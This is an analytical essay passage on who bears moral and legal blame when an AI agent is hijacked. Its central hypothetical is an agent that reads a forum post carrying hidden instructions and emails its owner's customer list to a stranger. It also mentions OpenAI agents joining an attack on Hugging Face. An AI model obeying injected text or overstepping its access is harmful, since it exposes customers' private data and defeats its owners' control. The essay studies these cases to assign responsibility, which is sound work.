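| The agent | The developer, whose tests had shown that the model ignores such warnings | The developer, and also the owner if the developer had told her |
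| The agent | Nobody | Nobody, unless someone should have known |

Records of the agent's actions would help establish who chose the forum. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using an interaction log to find out whether the user or the agent originated a harmful step, by looking for a chain of stated subgoals that connects the step to what the user wanted. In the forum case, the log would show that the agent opened the forum to make the repair, and that the idea of sending the customer list came from the post. It would not show what the owner or the developer knew.

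Kingston describes defendants charged with cybercrime who said that malicious software had taken over their computers. An owner who says that a stranger hijacked her AI agent is making a similar claim. One British teenager's lawyer persuaded a jury that such software might have launched an attack from the boy's computer and then erased itself. Under a prior fault rule, the court would also ask whether the defendant had knowingly left his computer open to the software.

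### The view that there is no fault at T1

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. He says responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and answer for it. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and must have *intrinsic intentionality*, which means that its thoughts are about something for the agent itself, not only for an observer. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but has not made a mistake.

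Keshet thinks a language model is like the thermometer. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one, often partly at random. The agent might therefore have left the forum alone if the owner had rerun the task, but Keshet does not regard random variation as choice. He takes the same view of models that write out their reasoning, because he thinks producing several options and selecting one by a score differs from weighing reasons.

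If Keshet is right, prior fault does not apply to the agent, because it never had the capacities that blame requires and so could not have lost them by reading the post. It would also need no excuse at T2, since it could not be blamed.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in an academic handbook, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. It argues that there is no point in holding something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it, and that present AI systems cannot feel anything. The chapter allows that this could change. If a scientist replaced a person's cells one by one with microchips that did the same job, it would no longer be obvious that a machine could not feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough for responsibility, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase.

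The main weakness in Keshet's argument is how much it relies on describing the mechanism. A neuroscientist could describe a human decision entirely in terms of cells firing, and the person might still have had reasons for it. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he has to show why this mechanism lacks it. He argues mainly that models learn words only in relation to other words. He cites evidence that text still dominates the output of models that also process images and sound, but this shows only that their grasp of images is limited. An agent that edits a file and then checks the result also has some contact with what its words refer to.

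Keshet could reply that this leaves the question open, and that nobody should punish something while the question remains open. That is a good reason not to punish agents, but it does not show that they cannot be at fault.

### Views on which an agent could be accountable

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides writers on AI and moral agency into two groups. Sceptics think current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Others think a system could in principle be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and normative judgment.

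There is a less demanding standard in criminal law. Giannini describes Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch's argument that people are criminally culpable when their conduct shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects, whatever they privately think or feel. On this view, a corporation can be culpable because it gathers information and makes decisions, and an AI system arguably does the same.

In the forum case, this test puts the fault at T1. An agent that has read the warning, has customer files within reach and opens the forum anyway acts as if the customers' privacy matters very little. When it sends the list at T2, its conduct looks more like a mistake, because it treats the transfer as part of the repair. A doctrine of prior fault would be useful for this kind of agent, which was culpable at T1 and mistaken at T2.

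Giannini objects that an AI system that can commit crimes may offend only because its creator gave it the ability to do so. She writes that this "appears to be an unsurmountable issue", but wants to compare AI systems with corporations, which are also human creations, before drawing a firm conclusion. A defender of Abbott and Sarch's test could reply that the maker's fault need not cancel the agent's, since two people can both be to blame for the same harm. The comparison with corporations is less helpful than it seems, because a corporation acts through people who can understand an accusation and feel the effects of a fine, and an AI agent has no such people inside it.

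Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, includes direct liability of the AI system itself among three ways the law could deal with offences by AI systems. Kingston explains that direct liability is easiest to defend for offences that require no guilty mind. A self-driving car that exceeds the speed limit, for example, has done everything the offence of speeding requires. But in such offences, prior fault has no missing mental state to replace.

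### Whether training removes the fault

The developer's training may have produced both the weakness that made the agent follow the post and the disposition that led it to open the forum. The weakness alone would not excuse the agent, just as a driver who did not choose to have epilepsy can still be to blame for driving when he knows he has it. The disposition is a harder case, because opening the forum is the act the agent would be blamed for.

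Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Behaviour produced by brainwashing or indoctrination fails the second requirement. People make a process their own by recognising, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them as a result.

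People are held responsible even though they do not choose their upbringing, so an agent is not excused merely because training shaped it. Training resembles an upbringing if it leaves the agent able to change course when it has a strong reason to. The training run in which OpenAI's agents were sometimes rewarded for probing their surroundings looks more like indoctrination. But on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a responsible agent must also see itself as open to blame, and it is doubtful that any present system does. A model's apology is poor evidence that it sees itself this way, because models have learned from many human apologies.

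### Whether the same agent acts at both times

*Actio libera in causa* assumes that the man who drank is the same man who broke the glass over a stranger's head. But whether the same AI agent opened the forum and sent the list depends on what counts as the agent.

If the agent is the trained model, it is the same agent at both times, because reading the forum does not change the model. But the same model may be running in thousands of other conversations, including some in which it heeds a similar warning. Blaming the model would mean blaming every running instance equally. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, some of OpenAI's agents joined in while others read the same messages and refused.

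A single run of the model is a better match for a person over an evening. The run starts with the owner's request and keeps a record of its earlier steps in its context, so the warning is still available when the run sends the list. The comparison fails if the agent asks a second agent to send the email, or if it saves the post's instruction to a file and a new run follows that instruction the next day.

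A third possibility is that the agent is the character the model is playing. A corrupting input might replace a helpful assistant with a different character, and the assistant could then say that it never sent anything. Courts do not accept this excuse from a drunk man who claims he was not himself. But he has one body and one life, which continue after he sobers up, while a character may have nothing that continues after the text changes. This problem does not arise in the forum case, because the agent is still trying to help its owner and is mistaken about how to do it.

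The transfer account has to establish that the two runs are the same agent, since a person's culpability cannot carry over to somebody else's act. The causal account can leave that question open, because if the first run was at fault for saving the instruction, the next day's leak is a consequence of what it did, whichever run sends the list. But the first run has ended by then, and it is hard to see what blaming it would involve.

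### A defect that nobody need be blamed for

Even if no agent can be at fault, an agent that opens a hostile forum while it has access to customer files has a defect that its developer should correct. Keshet can accept this, because he agrees that people may judge a model's output by moral standards without holding the model responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that if the aim is to prevent a repetition, a programmer may achieve it by repairing the system, even if no one is a candidate for punishment.

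Developers already publish standards for such situations. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a model should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. It should also be more sceptical of unreliable websites than of established tools, and resist attempts to undermine its values through manipulation or persistent pressure. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, similarly gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, files or tool outputs.

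By these standards the agent clearly went wrong at T2, when it sent the list. The rules on embedded instructions are less help at T1, because they cover what a model should do with a hostile text it already has. Another rule could require an agent, while it has access to private data, to get its owner's agreement before opening material it has reason to think hostile. This rule would be worth having even if, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns, nobody can ever fully prevent prompt injection.

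A security researcher, whose job is to read hostile text, can still use an agent with such a rule. The defect is the combination of hostile text, private data and a way to send that data out, so she can let her agent read the forum if she keeps the customer list where the agent can't reach it.

A more serious objection is that repairing the system does nothing for the people whose data it leaked. According to the handbook chapter, punishment can affirm a victim's dignity, but so can other practices, such as a funeral. However, people can honour the dead at a funeral without saying that anyone wronged them, and the firm's customers may reasonably want someone to admit fault. If the agent cannot do that, they will look to the people who built or deployed it.

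### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI systems may create a *responsibility gap*, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, they argue that people are responsible for a course of events only if they can control it once it has started. They conclude that it would be unfair to punish makers or users for the decisions of a system that learns and acts by itself, because nobody controls those decisions.

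An AI system might fill the responsibility gap if it could be responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that the gap is commonly thought to open when people deny that autonomous systems are moral agents. This is a difficulty for Keshet's conclusion that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions, because showing that a model cannot be responsible does not show that any particular person is.

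*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) finds the same gap in language models. Researchers, product designers, service providers, platform owners and users all contribute to what a model writes, but none controls a specific output, and each can cite the system's complexity to reduce their share of responsibility.

Dividing responsibility among many contributors is a separate problem, however. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge and nearly 200 people died. The assistant boatman had fallen asleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to show that responsibility can be very hard to divide among several people even when there is plenty of it. What different OpenAI employees knew before the attack on Hugging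 Face raises this problem more than it suggests a responsibility gap.

The chapter replies to Matthias and Sparrow with a case like Decina's, in which a driver with epilepsy is responsible for injuring a cyclist although he had no control over the car during his seizure. Likewise, an officer who gives a child soldier a gun is responsible if the child kills civilans. Responsibility therefore doesn't require control at the time of the harm (T2) if someone knowingly took the risk earlier (T1).

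This convincingly answers the argument from control, but as the chapter acknowledges, it closes the gap only when the harm was foreseeable. The chapter also names the user as the most obvious culprit, which is doubtful for many AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that users will find it hard to know an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only rarely and at random. The owner of a small firm may never have heard of prompt injection, whereas the agent's developer almost certainly has, and may have measured how often it succeeds.

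*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) instead traces responsibility through goals. If a system does something unexpected in pursuit of a goal that a person gave it, that person's responsibility for specifying the goal increases. The paper's example, a model that hacks another company to score well on a security test, closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. The chain from person to outcome would break only if a system could replace its goals with ones that nobody could trace to human input, which the paper says no existing system can do.

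That reply is less successful in the forum case. The owner wanted working software, but leaking her customer list served the goal of whoever wrote the post. Tracing responsibility through intention therefore leads to the attacker, who is certainly responsible but may be impossible to find. If the owner or developer is also at fault, the fault is carelessness about someone else's intentions. A defender could point out that the agent opened the forum in pursuit of the owner's goal. This shows how she contributed to the leak, but not that she should have expected it.

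Some agents may have no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that looking for a responsible human or company may then be futile, and treats the resulting lack of accountability as a problem society should try to fix.

### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent responsibility gaps before a system goes into use. They take the familiar idea that a drunk driver's responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, and extend it from one person to a group of people and machines.

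Their *tracing condition* requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy a system, to meet two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects.

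Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define meaningful human control by this tracing condition and a further condition, that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. The name "tracing" can be confusing, because philosophers also use it for the transfer account, in which culpability moves to a later act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition concerns only whether a suitably informed person exists, and doesn't involve any such transfer.

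The same person must meet both requirements. In one example, programmers know the limits of an autonomous weapon but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has bad intentions, but there is arguably still a responsibility gap.

The forum case could easily end the same way. The developer knows how often hidden instructions succeed, but expects owners to restrict what an agent can reach. The owner accepts that she is answerable for her customers' data, but thinks the agent is safe. To prevent this, the developer would have to explain the danger to her in terms she can use, or impose the restrictions itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar duty in aviation. Before a flight, a pilot should check that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought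 to, and the designers must not make that check unduly difficult.

A critic could object that the condition is too easy to meet if a developer need only understand that its model may leak data somewhere, since every large developer is in a position to understand that. The condition would be too hard to meet if the developer had to predict that the model will leak a particular firm's customer list on a given afternoon. This is the same issue as in Fischer and Tognazzini's dispute with Tiffany over how to describe what Jeff could foresee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that what counts as sufficient depends on the setting, as they say of the reasons to which a system must respond. For the forum agent, a reasonable test would be whether someone understood that the agent might send private data to a stranger after reading an untrusted page.

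### Why the maker's case fits the causal account

If the developer did know this, its release of the agent looks like fault at T1. But in *actio libera in causa* the same person acts at both times, whereas here the developer acts first and the agent acts later. The transfer account fits this case poorly because it carries a person's culpability from his earlier act to his own later one. The causal account needs no later act by the developer, because it treats the leak as a consequence of releasing the agent, much as a crash results from sending out a car with bad brakes.

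Under two of Hallevy's three models, the fault also lies in what a human did. In the first, which Kingston compares to setting a dog on someone, the AI system is an innocent agent and the person who instructed it is the offender. That would cover a user who told an agent to steal the list, but not a developer who only failed to prevent the theft. In the second, programmers or users may be liable if they knew an offence was a natural and probable consequence of their program or of how they used it. This is closer to the developer's position, although many developers could say they knew a leak was possible but did not think it probable.

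If attackers were the known danger, a developer bears some of the blame for a leak even though an attacker chose to cause it after the release. The attacker's choice can reduce the developer's share of the blame but cannot remove it. Similarly, a locksmith who sells a lock that he knows any burglar can open is partly to blame when a burglar opens it.

The causal account also faces the problem of moral luck. Two developers might be equally careless and release equally vulnerable agents, but attackers might find only one of the agents. Even if both developers deserve the same blame, the customers whose data leaked have a complaint against only one developer, so the outcome can still affect who is owed an apology or repair.

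In one respect, many developers have less excuse than the drinker, who can no longer stop himself by T2. A company that runs its model on its own computers can still monitor it, add safeguards or switch it off after release. If it learns in March that attackers are using the forum and does nothing until the leak in June, it is at fault throughout that period, even without a doctrine of prior fault. The doctrine is more relevant to a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, because that developer may have no way to take the model back.

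## Liability law for makers who release an AI system with a known weakness

Negligence law already works much like the causal account. The careless act can come long before the injury, and the claimant does not have to show that the defendant was at fault when the harm occurred. A civil court therefore doesn't need a doctrine of prior fault to hold a developer liable for releasing an agent with a known weakness. The court must still decide whether the release was careless and how an attacker's or user's contribution affects the developer's liability.

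### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that developers owe a duty to their customers, and perhaps to members of the public who come into contact with their products. As professionals, developers would have to meet a higher standard than ordinary users. Courts are more reluctant to recognise a duty when the loss is purely financial, so the owner of the firm in the forum case might do better to sue under her contract with the developer.

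Philosophers disagree about how precisely Jeff, the callous manager, had to foresee his later conduct. In negligence cases, courts have largely required only that the harm be foreseeable in general terms. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. An eight-year-old boy knocked one into the hole, causing an unforeseeable explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agents sometimes send private data to strangers doesn't have to foresee the particular forum, post or customer list.

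A developer can also be liable without knowing of the weakness. The German court in 1994 asked what the driver with epilepsy could personally have foreseen, but civil courts usually apply an objective standard for negligence. If a developer never tested its model, a court would ask what a competent developer would have found. Actual knowledge mainly makes the claimant's case easier to prove.

### One failure in 100,000 sessions

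Suppose a developer's tests show that its chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and it expects 10 million sessions in a year. The expected number of failures is 100. If failures are independent, the chance of between 80 and 120 in the year is about 95 per cent, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 10^43. Harm of this kind is therefore foreseeable, even though the developer cannot foresee which sessions will fail.

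Knowing about a weakness doesn't by itself make releasing the system careless. *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. In that case, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*).

Suppose 100 failures cost victims an average of $20,000 each, or $2 million in total. An automatic filter would prevent 80 of them. It would cost $900,000 to build and run, and it would also block 10,000 harmless sessions, each costing the user $10. The developer could then also pay staff to review suspicious conversations, which would prevent half of the remaining failures.

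| Precaution | Failures prevented | Loss avoided | Cost | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | 80 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | Yes |
| Staff review, in addition to the filter | 10 | $0.2 million | $3.0 million | No |

A developer that installs the filter and takes no further precautions has taken reasonable care, even though it can expect about 20 more people to be hurt. In criminal law terms, it knows that some users will be harmed. This knowledge does not make it negligent, because anyone who runs a railway also knows that some people will be hurt.

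The answer depends heavily on the figures. If the average loss were $400,000, perhaps because some failures ended in a death, staff review would prevent $4 million of harm, and the developer ought to pay for the review. Courts rarely make this calculation explicitly, and many people object to putting a price on a life.

The failure rate may also be wrong. A developer that ran only 10,000 test sessions and saw no failures could not claim a rate of 1 in 100,000. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its result is compatible with a rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in a year. Attacks also aren't independent, because once somebody finds an input that works and shares it, hundreds of people may use it on the same day.

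Occasional checks by staff would catch few failures at such low rates. If employees read 10,000 of the 10 million conversations, they would find a failure about once every ten years. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, raised this objection to the human oversight that the European Union then planned to require in its AI Act. The outcomes that matter most may be too rare to appear even in a representative sample, and people may react too slowly to prevent the harm when they do see one.

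*The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to argue that AI's benefits outweigh even large risks. It objects that this argument is too utilitarian for the law, and adds that several heads of AI companies have themselves said AI might end the world. A simpler answer is that *B* is the burden of the precaution, not the value of the whole product. A model's potential to help cure cancer is no reason to leave out the filter if the model could help just as well with it.

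### When somebody else exploits the weakness

Developers can also argue that the attacker caused the harm. Lawyers call an act that breaks the chain of causation a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. A stranger's deliberate crime often breaks the chain, but generally not if the risk of that crime was the reason the defendant had to take care.

In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), seven boys in custody escaped from an island in Poole Harbour and damaged a yacht. The yacht's owners alleged that the officers in charge had gone to bed. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the owners a duty of care, because boys escaping from an island were very likely to take a boat. The American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Torts* contains a similar rule, which applies even if the person who directly causes the harm commits a crime.

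Prompt injection fits this rule well. An agent that reads strangers' web pages needs protection because some strangers will try to exploit it. Jailbreaks fit it less clearly, since the user has deliberately defeated the safeguards and may be the person who gets hurt.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer does not intend what a jailbroken model does, but could be negligent if its tests revealed the danger and it added no safeguards. To argue that the jailbreak broke the chain of causation, the developer would have to prove who the user was and that he had jailbroken the model, and possibly also that the model's safeguards were adequate. This defence would succeed only if the jailbreak was sophisticated. That limit is sensible, because a developer should expect users to try well-known tricks. Requiring proof of the user's identity seems too strict, since a developer can use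 logs to prove a jailbreak without identifying anyone.

The paper also notes that common-law courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to act. Courts have convicted passengers who sat beside a driver and failed to stop him, but a developer is not present when somebody uses its model. This argument against liability is stronger for a model that people download than for one the developer can still monitor. In both cases, releasing the model is an act rather than a failure to act.

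### Defective designs and inadequate warnings

A claimant can also sue over the product itself. Under the American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. This test is close to the negligence test of whether the maker took reasonable precautions. The foreseeable risks include those from foreseeable misuse, so carmakers have to consider what happens in a crash even though crashing is not an intended use of a car.

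A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not warn the owner of a small firm that her AI agent might email her files to a stranger after reading a web page. Even a better warning would not excuse a developer that could reasonably have fixed the problem.

Warnings may also lose their force during a long session. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue that a long run of correct answers makes a later fabrication more dangerous because the user has stopped checking. They illustrate this with a very simplified mathematical model in which the output switches from sound legal argument to an invented case after six correct steps. They chose the model's inputs, so it shows how such a switch could happen but not how often it happens in real systems. Their conclusion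 that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk doesn't depend on the model, since chatbots have fabricated sources often enough for every developer to know about it.

American claimants face a further obstacle. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that courts have often refused to treat software as a product, reasoning that it supplies information and ideas. When courts refuse, the claimant must prove negligence.

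### The keeper of a dangerous animal

The common law has long held people liable for harm done by animals they know to be dangerous. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the harm it does whatever he knew about it. For other animals, his liability depends partly on whether he knew of the characteristic that made the harm likely or severe. That characteristic must be unusual in the species, or one the species shows only at particular times or in particular circumstances.

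The last possibility is the closest match to a susceptibility. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), frightened horses broke out of their field onto a main road, and one collided with a car. The keepers had not been careless about the fence, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two because they knew that horses behave this way only when frightened. A model that misbehaves only after reading certain text is similar.

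This rule is much stricter than negligence. In the earlier example, a developer that installed the filter would not be liable in negligence to the 20 remaining victims. Under a rule like the one in the Animals Act, it would have to compensate them because it knew about the tendency.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes a new statute modelled on the Act, with the user as the keeper. It treats the keeper's knowledge as relevant to dangerous species, but under the Act that knowledge matters only for other species. The user is also a doubtful choice of keeper, because she has not seen the developer's test results and cannot retrain the model. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer is more like the keeper. If people download the model, the keeper would be whoever runs it, provided that the developer passed on what it knew.

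### California's AB 316

California no longer lets defendants in civil cases use a version of Matthias and Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the decisions of a machine that acts by itself. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

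Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which covers both chatbots and agents.

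The ban is narrow because the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows a defendant to present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, reports that an amendment on 2 September 2025 clarified this. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved.

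Suppose the forum case happened in California and the firm's customers sued the developer. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to open the forum, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the leak, or that the attacker and the firm's owner were to blame. The section does not create a basis for suing, so the customers would still have to prove negligence or establish some other basis for their claim.

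AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but the developer can still use the same facts to argue that no competent developer could have expected an agent to act that way. A developer whose own tests had revealed the weakness could hardly argue this, so its test results would probably matter more than AB 316.

AB 316 resembles the rules that stop people from using a condition they created as a defence, since the developer built the autonomy it would blame for the harm. But courts applying those rules usually ask whether the defendant was at fault for creating the condition, for example by joining a violent gang. AB 316 has no such test, so it denies the defence to careful and careless developers alike, even though building an autonomous system is lawful and often useful.

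Barring a defence would be unfair if it made the developer automatically liable. The first version of Canada's section 33.1 was struck down partly because it allowed courts to convict people who had taken every reasonable precaution. Under AB 316, a developer that took reasonable care can still defeat a negligence claim.

### The European Union's directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault, and it counts software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the European Union corrected it in May 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

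Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to go on learning. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, explain that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and that a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

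The recitals also contain the European counterpart of AB 316. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

| The developer's argument | Negligence claim in California | Claim under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acted by itself | Not allowed | No defence |
| An attacker exploited the weakness | May reduce liability, or remove it if the attack was unforeseeable | Does not reduce liability if the product was defective |
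| The injured person was careless | May reduce liability | May reduce or remove liability |
| Nobody could have known about the weakness | Allowed, as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable | A defence only if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed it |
| The contract excludes liability | Sometimes works | Does not work against the injured person |

Lawyers often call the fourth argument the state-of-the-art defence. It does not depend on what the particular manufacturer knew. The relevant period lasts as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, including any time when the manufacturer can still supply software updates. A developer that learns of a weakness after release therefore cannot use its ignorance on release day as a defence. Member states may keep or introduce rules that remove the state-of-the-art defence, but new rules must be limited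 to specific kinds of product.

The defence concerns whether anyone could have discovered a defect, not whether anyone could have fixed it. Security researchers and developers have described prompt injection publicly for years, so a manufacturer could not use the defence for a leak caused by that general kind of attack. It would have to argue instead that the product was not defective, because the public is not entitled to expect an agent that nobody can fool. That argument might work for an experimental research tool, but it would be much weaker for an agent the manufacturer advertised as safe to trust with passwords.

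The directive also helps claimants with proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

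For AI agents, the directive's main gap is in the kinds of harm it covers. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that people do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. It does not cover data leaks or purely financial losses on their own. The leak of the firm's customer list falls outside the directive, though the customers may have a claim under data protection law. If an agent deleted a family's only copies of their photographs, the parents could claim for any resulting financial loss.

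Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software. The recitals also distinguish software from information, such as the content of an e-book. A manufacturer might argue that a chatbot's dangerous advice is information. The injured person could reply that the software was unsafe because it generated that advice.

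### What courts have decided

Courts have decided very little about the liability of developers that knew of a weakness in their AI systems. In the best known case about blaming an AI system, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before the flight. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

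The Office of Senate Floor Analyses gives Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an example of the defence that AB 316 bars, and says there are no examples of a defendant succeeding with that defence. It quotes a news report that the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but the phrase was the tribunal's summary of what the airline's position amounted to. The case involved a company that used a chatbot, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's developer was liable.

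In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed. As Mukherjee and Chang explain, the judge distinguished what the chatbot expressed from how the company had designed the app. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

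The judge had to assume that the mother's factual allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others, but a settlement is not a finding of fault. The claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* are also only allegations.

Restrepo and colleagues point to another case at an early stage, *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York court let negligence and product liability claims over the design of an algorithm proceed. The case concerns social media, so it is only indirectly relevant to chatbots. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing any company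 of breaking the law.

Courts have gone further with people who use AI carelessly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge penalised them because they kept vouching for the cases after the court questioned their existence. Lawyers in several early cases said they had not known that a chatbot could make things up. Restrepo and colleagues think this excuse has become much weaker since 2024, because professional bodies have published guidance on the danger. English judges take a similar approach to intoxication and do not ask whether a particular drinker knew what alcohol can do.

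A person supervising an AI system may be easier to prosecute than the company that developed it. After a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Using the system's design as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the nearest person to everyone whose choices shaped an AI system. Their proposal, *operational agency*, would not make the system a legal person. A court would instead treat three of its features as evidence about the people behind it:

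- The goals it pursues are evidence of intention.
- Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of foresight.
- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care those people took.

The court would then draw a graph of how developers, deployers, users and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the people and companies.

In October 2023, a driverless car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. The car's sensors had detected her, but the software classified the event as a side collision and followed its default rule to pull over. There was no driver to blame, but people had written that rule before the accident, and a court could ask whether they should have allowed for somebody being under the car.

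The second kind of evidence is the least convincing. If an agent writes in its reasoning that opening a forum may cause a leak, this shows that the agent could predict the leak, but not that the developer foresaw it. The developer's test results would be much better evidence.

Mukherjee and Chang describe their framework as both a sword and a shield. A developer could use the same evidence to argue that its safeguards were sound and the system's behaviour was unforeseeable. An exemption for unforeseeable behaviour is reasonable, but it has to apply only when the kind of harm was unforeseeable. Otherwise every developer would qualify, because nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do.

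*The AI Criminal Mastermind* is more pessimistic about criminal law. It considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear criminal liability in only one of the 20 combinations, for a user who tells an agent to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on the party's knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine there is none. Five of those nine concern the AI agent itself, which the paper assumes cannot be guilty, so the count makes the gap look larger than it is.

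Its most useful proposal for prior fault comes from Australian law. A court can infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices without finding one employee who knew everything. This would help in a case like OpenAI's, where different employees knew of different warning signs.

### Objections to holding developers liable

Developers can object that every model has known weaknesses, so liability for them would amount to a ban. This objection is fair against a rule like the one in the Animals Act, which would make a developer pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented, although paying is different from having to withdraw the product. The objection is weak against negligence, because the developer in the earlier example was careless only if it left out the filter.

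Showing that competitors release models with the same weakness may not protect a developer from liability. In English law, professionals can often defend themselves by showing that a responsible body of their peers would have done the same, but the practice must withstand logical scrutiny. Judge Learned Hand took a similar view in the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

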